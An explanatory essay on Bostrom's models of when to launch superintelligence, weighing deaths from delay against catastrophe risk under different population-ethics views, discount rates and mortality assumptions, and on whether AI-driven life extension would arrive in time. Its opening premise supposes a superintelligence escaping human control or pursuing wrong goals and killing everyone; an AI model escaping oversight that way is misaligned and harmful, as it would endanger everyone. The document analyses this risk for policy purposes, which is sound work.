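# How weighting near and remote generations changes the case for slowing AI

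## What delay costs, what it protects, and who is counted

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. It might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so that people now alive could live far longer than anyone before them. It might also escape human control and kill everyone. Some people want to slow AI development to give safety research time to reduce this danger, but some people alive today would then die before any cures arrived.

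Whether delay is worth that loss depends partly on facts about AI that nobody yet knows, and partly on whose lives and deaths we count. The answer may change depending on whether we count only the about 8.3 billion people now alive, add their children and grandchildren, or include everyone who might ever live.

### What slowing AI could mean

In the mildest form of slowing, the same technology arrives some years later. Governments can cause this unintentionally, through policies adopted for other reasons. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the examples of export restrictions on chips and taxes on data centres, which would probably slow AI whatever their purpose.

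In a pause before full use, by contrast, developers become able to use superintelligence but hold it back for testing and repair. A company ahead of its rivals could do this alone until one of them caught up, or a government could order it. The United States and China could also agree to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

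In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty has no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. A temporary ban would mean a long delay to the benefits, while a permanent one would prevent anyone from ever getting them.

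Calculations about timing usually assume a single launch date, when people put superintelligence into full use and its risks and benefits both begin. "Catastrophe" here means that the launch goes wrong and everyone dies. Real deployment would probably be more gradual, as Bostrom concedes, but a single date makes the trade-off easier to see.

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer and to find out how safe it already is, so that the people in charge know whether to go ahead. Neither happens just because time passes. If a pause drives the work into secret or military programmes, which Bostrom thinks is a real possibility, the extra years may add very little safety or even make things worse. Meanwhile, the world stays exposed to other dangers, such as war and engineered diseases, that a well-behaved superintelligence might have helped to prevent.

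### The deaths in a year of waiting

Bostrom's figure is 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Demographers' estimates are slightly higher. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that Our World in Data keeps up to date, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million. *All countries*, a table of United Nations projections published by the French demographic institute INED, gives 7.7 deaths per thousand people for 2026.

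Delay would not cause all of these deaths. Some people die in accidents that no medicine could undo, and others would die before a new treatment reached them. If the launch ended in catastrophe, an earlier date would have saved nobody. So 62 million is closer to a ceiling on the deaths a year of delay would cause, at today's death rates, than to an estimate of them. These deaths would also occur around the launch date rather than now. If a delay moves the launch from 2036 to 2037, the people who lose their chance are roughly those who die in the year between, and Ritchie and Mathieu expect yearly deaths to keep rising as the world's population ages.

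But a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people, so each percentage point of catastrophe probability adds 83 million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability).

Counting deaths leaves out how much life each person loses. Someone who dies at 80 ordinarily loses far fewer years than someone who dies at 5. If superintelligence could restore old people to youthful health, most of that difference would disappear, and someone who died at 80 just before the treatment arrived would have lost about as many years as a child who died then. For this reason, such calculations often add up years of life instead of deaths.

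The 0.75% figure is also misleading if applied to every future year. It is the average mortality hazard, a living person's yearly chance of dying, across a world population that includes many young people, and the hazard climbs steeply with age. Someone who faced a constant 0.75% hazard would live another 133 years on average, which is plainly wrong for people today. Bostrom's model instead gives everyone a constant hazard of 2.5% a year. This produces a sensible average of 40 more years of life, but it more than triples the number of deaths in the first year.

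### People who exist and people who might

The Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) describes Linda, the happy daughter Lucia and Leo would have had if they had met. Linda is a merely possible person, someone whose existence depends on what other people do. Would the world have been better with her in it?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often taken to be those who already exist. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley traces many such views to two claims: that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for somebody, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because a person who never exists has no level of welfare to compare. Together, these claims imply that it is no loss if a possible person never exists. The philosopher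 Jan Narveson summarized this attitude: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

On an impersonal view, good lives add value whoever lives them, so possible future people count. The best-known version is the total view. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) defines this as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. On the total view, a world with Linda in it is better than one without her, as long as nobody else is worse off.

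Much of the argument over AI depends on this difference, because a catastrophe would both kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing. The deaths are terrible on either view, and Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill note that even a strict person-affecting theorist has reason to reduce the risk of extinction, since doing so protects people now alive. The absence of later generations is a further loss in itself only on an impersonal view. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the usual argument for delay as relying heavily on that further loss, since the shorter lives of people today look negligible compared with all the generations a catastrophe would prevent. This is a longtermist argument, meaning that it gives great weight to how our actions now affect the far future.

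### Three ways to draw the near circle

The group "people who already exist" is less clear than it sounds, because there are several ways to favour the near generations, and they differ in how they treat children who have not been born.

The narrowest circle is presentism, on which only people alive now count. Bostrom's calculations for existing people use this circle, which is practical because demographers can say how many people are in it and how old they are. But Greaves's survey *Population axiology* finds few if any serious defenders of presentism as a moral theory. The survey compares two futures in which everyone is someone not yet born. In one, everyone has a blissful life, and in the other, everyone has a hellish one. Presentism implies that neither future is better than the other, which Greaves calls obviously absurd.

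Necessitarianism is the view that the only people who count are those who will exist whatever we choose. They include some people who are not yet alive, such as a baby due next month, whose birth no decision about AI will affect. The view excludes anyone whose existence depends on the decision, and for a large policy that soon means nearly everyone born. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives the example of a carbon policy that changes when and how people conceive their children. A child conceived at another moment is a different child. Slowing AI would have the same effect because it would change jobs, incomes and plans across the world.

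(Greaves also discusses actualism, on which everyone who does or will actually exist counts. It is perhaps the most popular of these theories among philosophers, but it makes an awkward guide to timing, because who will actually exist depends on the very decision one is trying to make.)

The remaining option, more a rule of thumb than a philosophical theory, is to count everyone born within a chosen number of years. It fits the way many people think about their children and grandchildren. Ritchie and Mathieu report projections of around 135 million births a year over the next two decades, so a 20-year limit would add about 2.7 billion people to the 8.3 billion alive today. The rule conflicts with strict person-affecting views, since many of those 2.7 billion will exist only if events go a certain way. Anyone who uses it must also decide whether to count only the loss to children who are born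 and then die in a catastrophe, or also the loss to children whom an earlier catastrophe prevents from being born. People who feel strongly about the deaths may feel little about the prevented births.

A family might include a grandmother of 80, her grandchild of 5, and a great-grandchild not yet conceived. If the grandchild became a parent at about 30, the great-grandchild would be born in about 25 years.

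| Who counts | Grandmother, 80 | Grandchild, 5 | Great-grandchild, not yet conceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now (presentism) | Yes | Yes | No |
| People who will exist whatever we choose (necessitarianism) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone born within 20 years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone born within 40 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone who might ever live (impersonal view) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

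The first two rows match, but for different reasons. On presentism, the great-grandchild doesn't count because the child hasn't been born yet. Once born, the child counts as much as anybody, so a planner who chooses a presentist policy today may regret it in 30 years without having changed principles. On necessitarianism, the child doesn't count because the child's existence is not settled. A catastrophe before the birth would prevent it, and even without a catastrophe, a delay would probably lead to the birth of a different child.

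Some philosophers soften that last step by taking a wide person-affecting view. Thornley distinguishes narrow views, on which only the same person can count as existing in two outcomes, from wide views, which also pair up different people. On a wide view, the great-grandchild born after a delay can stand in for the one who would have been born without it, so the child's welfare matters when we compare two futures that both go well. The wide view does not help when one of the futures is a catastrophe, because then there is nobody to pair the child with. It is also unclear what these views imply when every option carries some chance of catastrophe, as with AI. Thornley describes extending person-affecting views to risky choices as an open question.

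Greaves has a further objection to necessitarianism, which can be restated using this family. Suppose the great-grandchild will exist under either of two plans. The first is much better for the great-grandchild, and the second is slightly better for the grandmother. If these are the only options, the child counts, and the first plan can be chosen. Now add a third plan under which the child never exists. The child no longer counts, so the second plan ranks above the first, although nothing about either of them has changed. That reversal is hard to accept, and including extinction as a third possibility would cause it.

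### Discounting

A discount rate also favours the near term, by reducing the weight of later benefits by a percentage each year. Economists discount for several reasons, and Bostrom isolates one, pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. The mortality hazard already accounts for the chance that a person will die before enjoying the benefit, so including that chance in the discount rate would count it twice.

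At a discount rate of 3%, a good year of life ten years from now has about 74% of the weight of a good year today. The weight falls to about 22% at fifty years and about 5% at a hundred. So although the 5-year-old grandchild is inside every circle in the table, a year of that child's life has nearly full weight at age 6 but only about 5% at age 105. Discounting doesn't necessarily exclude the great-grandchild, whose first year of life, 25 years from now, has a weight of about 47% if the child counts at all.

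A planner can count only people now alive and also discount their later years, as Bostrom does in several models. But the two choices need separate defences, because a reason for leaving out people who may never exist doesn't justify caring less about a living child's old age.

### The quantities behind every calculation

Once a planner has settled who counts and how much, the rest of the calculation depends on a few numbers. The first is today's risk, p0, the probability that a launch now would kill everyone. The second is safety progress, the share by which each year of waiting cuts that probability. If p0 were 20% and safety progress were 10% a year, the risk would fall to 18% after one year, 16.2% after two and about 7% after ten. The first year lowers the risk by two percentage points and the second by 1.8, so with steady progress each further year of waiting lowers it by less than the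 one before.

The benefits of a successful launch depend on how far the mortality hazard would fall from its present level, m0, to a new one, m1, and on how much better life would become. When the benefits arrive matters as much as their size, because a treatment that reaches people 20 years after launch does nothing for those who die in the meantime.

The last number is the loss from each year of waiting, which depends on who is counted. For people now alive, the loss is the deaths among them and, for the survivors, a year spent in the old conditions instead of the new. Someone who also counts later generations has to add the extinction hazard, the yearly chance that something other than the launch of superintelligence destroys humanity. Even a small hazard weighs heavily on an impersonal view, because it also threatens everyone who would have lived afterwards.

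## Counting only people now alive

If only people now alive count, every year of waiting looks harmful, because some of them will die before the cures arrive. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a person-affecting perspective favours speed, since advanced technology might save people alive today who are at risk of dying within the next century. His 2026 paper develops this argument in a series of models.

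Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so before long. The patient also has to decide when to have the operation, since a better surgeon may become available later but the patient may die waiting. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the common one with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette goes home safe, whereas people who give up superintelligence will still die of something else.

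### Launch now or never

Suppose the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. Bostrom estimates that without it the average person has about 40 years left, which is life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30), rounded. He assumes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

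If a launch kills everyone with probability p, the average is (1 − p) × 1,400 years of life. This exceeds 40 years when p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. In terms of the two hazards, the condition is p < 1 − m1/m0.

The tolerable risk depends on how much life a launch would add. If remaining life grew only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing proved hard to treat, the tolerable risk would drop to 33%. If each year after launch were also twice as good as a year now, it would rise to 67% in the 60-year case and 98.6% in the 1,400-year case.

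This arithmetic is correct. On these assumptions, a sizeable chance of extinction does not necessarily make superintelligence a bad bet for the people now alive, at least if the bet is judged by average length of life. In the discussion under the online version of the paper, Bostrom explains that he included the model because some opponents of AI had claimed or implied that any such chance does.

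But the model shows little more than that. At a risk of 97%, launching gives a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying today. That averages 42 years, slightly better than 40. Hardly anyone would take that gamble, and Bostrom doesn't say they should. He told commenters that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the model doesn't account for how the extra years are distributed or for the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He also said he had picked the 1,400 figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point.

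Another problem is that the comparison is with never launching, which is easy to improve on. A patient who learns that surgery is better than no surgery still doesn't know whether to have it this week. Suppose that one year of research would halve the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. Launching today would give an average of 1,120 years of life, and launching next year would give about 1,230, after allowing for the people who die in between. Launching today would then clearly be a mistake, even though it is far better than never launching.

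The probability p is the chance that everyone dies, which may be lower than the chance that people lose control of the system. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive. On his assumptions, the tolerable probability of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals could therefore be higher than 97%.

### Choosing a date

It is more useful to ask how long to wait before launching superintelligence. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people can launch at any time t, measured in years from now, and the aim is to choose the t that gives people now alive the most years of life on average. Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and Bostrom later treats the years before it exists separately from a deliberate pause afterwards.

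Some of those years come before the launch. If the annual hazard of death is a constant m0, the share of people who survive a wait of t years is e^(−m0 t), and the average person lives (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 years of it. At Bostrom's hazard of 2.5%, 78% of people survive a ten-year wait, and the average person lives 8.8 of the ten years.

The remaining years come after the launch, and a person gets them only by surviving the wait and then surviving the launch itself. The catastrophe probability at time t is p0 e^(−rt), because safety research keeps reducing it. (The rate r is the continuous version of yearly safety progress. A cut of 10% a year corresponds to r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.) A person who survives both has 1/m1 years left on average. Adding the two parts gives the expected number of life-years:

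E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1

To find the best date, consider what happens if everyone waits slightly longer. Research cuts the catastrophe probability p at the rate r × p. Meanwhile people die at the rate m0, but a share p of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so only m0 × (1 − p) lose the long life they would otherwise have had. Waiting also gives people a little more ordinary life, which is worth very little beside 1,400 years and enters the sum as m1. The gains and losses balance when

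r p + m1 = m0 (1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

This is the risk at which to launch. While the catastrophe probability is above it, waiting is worthwhile, and once the probability has fallen to it, further waiting costs more life than it saves. The time it takes to get there from the starting risk p0 is

t = (1/r) ln[p0 (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best delay is zero.

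The formula for the risk at launch doesn't include the starting risk, so worlds that begin at 80% and 30% risk should both launch at the same level of risk, although the 80% world has to wait longer to reach it. If safety never improves (r = 0), the formula reduces to 1 − m1/m0, the 97% limit from the launch-or-never choice.

### A worked case

If the starting risk is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, the launch risk is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), or about 18.6%. The risk takes about eight months to fall from 20% to 18.6%, so the best delay is about eight months.

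The wait is so short because the lives it saves and the lives it loses are equal almost from the start. In the model, a first year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, which prevents 166 million expected deaths in a population of 8.3 billion. During that year, 2.5% of the population, or about 208 million people, die. A fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the other 166 million lose a long life because of the delay.

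The eight-month figure is less definite than it looks. Average life expectancy is 1,120 years if AI is launched at once, 1,121 after eight months, and 1,094 after five years. The 27 years lost by waiting five years instead of eight months are a lot by present standards, but they are only 2.4% of the total, and the extra wait would cut the chance of extinction from 18.6% to 11.8%. Someone with even a modest additional reason to avoid extinction might accept that loss. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years.

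The result is also sensitive to the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows how to measure precisely. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives no delay if progress is below about 9% a year and a delay of 2.7 years if it is 15%. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the particular numbers.

In the basic timing model, lengthening an already long life after launch does not change the best delay by much. With a million years in place of 1,400, the delay in the worked case falls from eight months to five, and if the starting risk is 50%, it falls from 9.4 years to 9.1. This contradicts another commenter on Bostrom's paper, who complained that a figure of a million or a billion years would have produced an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. A longer life after launch makes it worse to die before the launch, but it also makes it worse to die in the launch, and the two effects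 largely cancel. If life after launch averaged only 60 years, however, the best delay in the worked case would be nearly 11 years.

### Why slow and fast safety progress both favour an early launch

The table gives some of Bostrom's results for other starting risks and rates of progress. The second column follows from his formula but does not appear in his table.

| Safety progress per year | Risk at which to launch | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
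|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | 69% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

One entry differs from the published version. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's paper lists 14.3 years, the same as the neighbouring cell. The formula gives 31.4 years, and a commenter who rebuilt the table found the misprint.

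In the column for a 50% starting risk, the best delay rises from zero to 9.4 years and then falls to 1.7 as safety progress speeds up. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that launching is best even at a risk above 50%. When progress is very fast, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 1%, which takes less than two years. The delays are longest at intermediate speeds, where a lower risk is still worth waiting for but research takes a long time to achieve it.

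Slow progress therefore leads to some alarming recommendations. With progress of 1% a year, people in the model should launch immediately at 50-50 odds, because most of those waiting for better odds would die before the odds improved much.

The most extreme recommendation, to launch immediately in some cases at a risk as high as 95%, has attracted the most attention. Haggstrom stresses it in *Full speed ahead!*, a hostile reply to the paper. In the table above, launching at that risk is recommended only if safety research never makes any progress. Progress of just 0.1% a year changes the recommendation to waiting 17 years, and a modest discount rate changes it to never launching.

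### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far every year of life has counted equally, whether it comes next year or in the year 3000. Bostrom goes on to add a discount rate, an improvement in the quality of life and an aversion to risk, each on top of the last. With safety progress of 10% a year, the best delays become:

| What the model includes | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
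|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years greatly reduces the benefit of a successful launch. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 years at today's value, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. The expected 40 years without superintelligence is worth about 18. A successful launch multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by less than 2, compared with 35 without discounting. In the launch-or-never choice, the tolerable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

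The timing formula changes only slightly. If d is the discount rate, the best delay becomes

t = (1/r) ln[p0 (m0 + d + r)/(m0 − m1)]

In the worked case, this delays the launch by about two years. The change is much larger when safety improves slowly. With progress of 1% a year, the recommended wait grows from zero to 29 years if the starting risk is 50%, and from 14 years to 76 if it is 80%. At the mortality rate the model assumes, only about 15% of people now alive would survive the 76 years to see the launch, and the rest would live out ordinary lives.

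Making life after launch twice as good moves the dates earlier again, but higher quality can move them only so far, for the same reason that million-year lives made little difference. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, people facing a risk above 34% should wait however good life after launch would be. If it were ten times as good as life now, a world starting at 50% risk would still wait 4.1 years.

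A better quality of life after launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% and no change in quality of life, Bostrom finds that raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% and then to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 11.3 and then 12.5. If life after launch is twice as good, the same increases shorten the best delay from 7.7 years to 6.7 and then 5.7.

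Impatience affects the case for waiting in two opposing ways. An impatient person cares less about the distant centuries that a launch would add, and so has less reason to gamble for them, which favours waiting. But an impatient person also dislikes putting off a better life, which favours launching sooner. If a year after launch is no better than a year before it, only the first effect applies. Once life after launch is good enough, the second effect outweighs the first.

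How much better life must become to reverse the effect of discounting depends on how fast safety improves. Bostrom's tables show this, but his summary of the result omits it. With progress of only 1% a year and a starting risk of 80%, doubling the quality of life is not enough, and the same increases in the discount rate lengthen the delay from 22 years to 27 and then 31. When safety barely improves, the choice is close to one between launching and never launching, so the size of the benefit matters most, and discounting reduces it.

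Bostrom's last addition is risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus. He represents this with a standard curve on which the value of x years of life is proportional to x raised to the power 0.74. Doubling someone's remaining years then multiplies their value by only about 1.67, so an even chance of doubling them or dying is a bad bet. The exponent comes from health economics, where estimates usually fall between 0.65 and 0.85. Across that range, the delay in the worked case runs from 1.9 years at 0.65, the most cautious setting, to about two months at 0.85.

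This caution is fairly mild. In the original launch-or-never choice, without discounting, it would lower the tolerable risk only from 97% to about 93%. Haggstrom suspects that ordinary people, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would balk at even 1%. He offers no survey, but if he is right and they were thinking only of themselves, they would place almost no value on years beyond a normal lifespan, and an exponent near 0.74 could not describe their preferences.

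The curve also favors delay even when waiting barely reduces the risk. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best delay is 1.9 years, during which the risk falls only to 49.9%. That reduction can't explain the delay, which instead comes from the curve's shape. Because the curve is steepest near zero, it puts a very high value on a little assured life before taking the risk, much as a patient might put off an operation to have one more summer. The model counts life from today rather than from birth, so an 80-year-old and an 8-year-old both start at zero.

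### Testing the mortality hazard

All these results assume a constant 2.5% risk of death each year, although only about 0.75% of people now die each year. The higher figure gives a realistic average for remaining life, which is what matters when the choice is between launching and never launching. But the best launch date depends on how many people will die during the next year of waiting, and the model's figure for that is more than three times the real one.

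In the worked case, the first year of waiting prevents 166 million expected deaths from catastrophe. At the real death rate, about 62 million people die during that year. A fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so the delay deprives about 50 million people of a long life, compared with 166 million in the model. Waiting therefore prevents more than three expected deaths for each long life lost.

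If m0 is 0.75% and nothing else changes, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 18.6% to 6%, and the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years. (All figures in this test are new calculations using Bostrom's method and are not in his paper.) The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27* makes the related point that a person-affecting view favours speed less once long lives look likely anyway. In both cases, people in less danger of dying can wait longer for better odds.

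Eleven years is too long, though, because the 0.75% rate describes a population that new births keep young. Bostrom counts only people alive today, a group that gains no new members, so its average age and death rate rise over time. The balance between gains and losses still holds when the hazard changes over time, as long as m0 is the hazard at launch.

If the hazard starts at 0.75% and rises by about 0.06 percentage points each year, the average person still has 40 years to live, and the best delay in the worked case is seven years. The real hazard would probably rise more slowly at first, partly because babies, who die at fairly high rates, would grow into the safest years of childhood. So the best delay is probably between seven and 11 years.

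| Starting risk and yearly safety progress | Hazard of 2.5% throughout | Hazard rising from 0.75% | Hazard of 0.75% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk, 10% progress | At once | At once | At once |
| 20% risk, 10% progress | 8 months | 7 years | 11 years |
| 50% risk, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 80% risk, 10% progress | 13.8 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| 20% risk, 50% progress | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.4 years |

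The correction makes no difference when the starting risk is 5% and progress is 10% a year, because launching at once is best under any of these hazards. It makes only a modest difference when research is very fast. But for someone who puts today's risk at 20% and expects slower progress, it lengthens the best delay from months to many years, even with no weight given to future generations.

This point seems to have gone largely unnoticed. Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper for its moral outlook and for not discussing whether the world's people would consent to such a gamble, but not for its death rate. None of the comments under the paper's online version compares the 2.5% hazard with the number of people who actually die each year.

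Recalculating the best delay each year would not postpone the launch forever. Suppose the best delay today is three years. One commenter thought the answer would again be three years a year from now, because the people then alive will still have an average of 40 years left. But a year of safety research will have lowered the starting risk, so the new answer will be two years.

The length of the wait does depend somewhat on whether the planner updates the group being counted. A planner who each year counts everyone then alive keeps adding new children, so the group's death rate stays near 0.75%. In the worked case, that planner would wait about 11 years. A planner who counts only the people alive today would launch sooner, because that group's death rate rises as it ages.

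Correcting the hazard has a smaller effect in the models that include discounting and better lives. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the worked case moves from an immediate launch to a delay of about two years. With a starting risk of 50%, the delay rises from 6.7 years to between 9 and 11. In these models, impatience replaces deaths as the main reason not to wait, because survivors spend each extra year in the old conditions instead of the new ones.

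## Whether life extension would come in time

In Bostrom's models, death rates drop on the day of a successful launch. In practice, researchers would first have to find out what to treat, design a drug and test it on people. Regulators would have to approve it, and manufacturers would have to make enough for billions of patients. At today's death rates, a lag of five to ten years would mean 315 to 630 million deaths even after a perfect launch.

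### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known argument for a short lag in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI, by which he means something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after it is built.

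Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many could have been made much earlier. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

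He doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Cells need days or weeks to grow, animal studies take months, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that useful ideas can go unnoticed, but weaker evidence for a particular multiple such as ten, because it was chosen in hindsight as the one bacterial curiosity that turned out to matter.

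Amodei's prediction about lifespan is shakier. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his argument that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, and that a compressed 21st century could double it again to 150. He made a similar prediction at Davos in January 2025, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025). But for most of the 20th century, the gains came largely from preventing deaths between infancy and middle age. Saving a baby can add 80 years of life, but saving a 90-year-old from a heart attack adds only a few. Once nearly everyone survives to old age, these gains run out, and a second doubling would require slowing or reversing ageing.

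### From a discovery to a longer life

Clinical trials are the obvious bottleneck. Amodei blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need very large studies to tell whether it is worth taking. Strong drugs can get through trials faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He considers about a year from start to finish realistic for a drug that works really well.

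The vaccines are a favourable example, because so many people were catching COVID-19 that a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon appeared. Ageing takes decades, and Amodei accepts that drugs against it will need a faster way of testing, perhaps with better animal and cell models.

A real rejuvenation treatment might not need decades of testing, though. Roughly 5% of 80-year-olds in rich countries die each year. If a treatment cut that to 0.5%, a trial with a few thousand volunteers could detect the difference within a year or so. The trial could not rule out that the treatment causes cancer 15 years later. Regulators would have to decide whether to let people take that risk, and many 80-year-olds would probably want to.

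Then the treatment has to reach people. Amodei is optimistic because medicines that work generally get used. Bostrom is more cautious and expects new treatments to need further time after their trials to reach a globally significant scale. Survival is very unequal even in a rich country like the United States, where *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that in 2014 the top 1% of earners outlived the bottom 1% by 10 years among women and almost 15 among men. Access to medicine explains only part of that gap, since poor people also smoke more and illness itself reduces earnings, but the gap still makes it hard to expect an expensive new therapy to reach rich and poor at the same time. Wohns and Promislow (2025), in *Lessons for Responsible Geroscience From the History of Longevity*, call for fair access to treatments for ageing.

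Unequal access to life extension would change the calculation for people now alive. One commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live 1,400 years. Average remaining life across the population would then rise by about four hours.

### Why a lag does not make launching less urgent

If treatments took ten years to arrive after launch, it might seem that there was less reason to hurry. In Bostrom's basic model, that is mostly wrong. Take the earlier worked case, with a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year. If people go on dying at the old rate for ten years after launch, the best delay rises only from eight months to nine. A 20-year lag raises it to ten months. (These figures, and the later ones for the worked case, are new calculations using Bostrom's method, including his 2.5% death rate.)

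Many people die in the lag between launch and cure, whatever the launch date. Postponing the launch by a year still postpones the cure by a year, so another year's worth of people die before it arrives.

The lag matters much more to someone who discounts the future, because a launch brings the danger immediately and the benefit later. At a 3% discount rate, a 10-year lag lengthens the best delay in the worked case from 2.6 years to 5.9, and a 20-year lag to 9.8.

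### The demographic case against much longer lives

A more basic doubt is whether very long lives are possible at all. In 2024, the longevity researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a paper arguing that radical life extension, which they defined as a continued rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per calendar year, is implausible this century. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a news report on the paper, they studied the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States, and found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990. At recent death rates, only 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in these places would reach 100.

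They also calculated that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut in death rates from all causes. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, Olshansky attributes the slowdown to the limits of curing one disease at a time. A person saved from cancer at 85 still has an 85-year-old's heart, lungs and brain, and something else soon fails. Curing cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, and curing heart disease about 4.5. Curing all fatal diseases would raise it to about 90.

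Curing all diseases would not necessarily let people live for centuries. If superintelligence cured every major disease but left ageing alone, and life expectancy rose to 90 worldwide, the average person now alive would have a little under 60 years left instead of 40. That is close to the 60-year case discussed earlier, in which the tolerable risk is far lower and the best delay in the worked case is nearly 11 years. Much of the argument for haste therefore depends on treating ageing as well as curing diseases such as cancer and heart disease.

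Other demographers dispute how far progress has slowed. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined death rates from 1992 to 2019 in 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. Average gains in life expectancy fell by about half, but in the tenth of regions where people live longest, men's life expectancy was still rising by 77 days a year in the 2010s, compared with 90 in the 1990s. They conclude that further gains remain possible and that the slowdown is closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, many of which better health care and habits might prevent.

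Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, side more with Olshansky. They used six forecasting methods to estimate how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. For the later group, the forecast rise is between 0.22 and 0.29 years, and none of the birth years studied reaches an average of 100. More than half of the slowdown comes from children under five, whose death rates are already so low that little can be gained by reducing them further. For that reason, doubling the forecast improvement in death rates does not remove the slowdown.

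The difference between the two studies is small compared with what Amodei predicts. Even if life expectancy rose by 77 days a year, it would increase by only about eight years over the next four decades, and adding 70 years would take more than three centuries. On either study's figures, people now alive have little hope of living much longer if medicine only keeps improving as it has.

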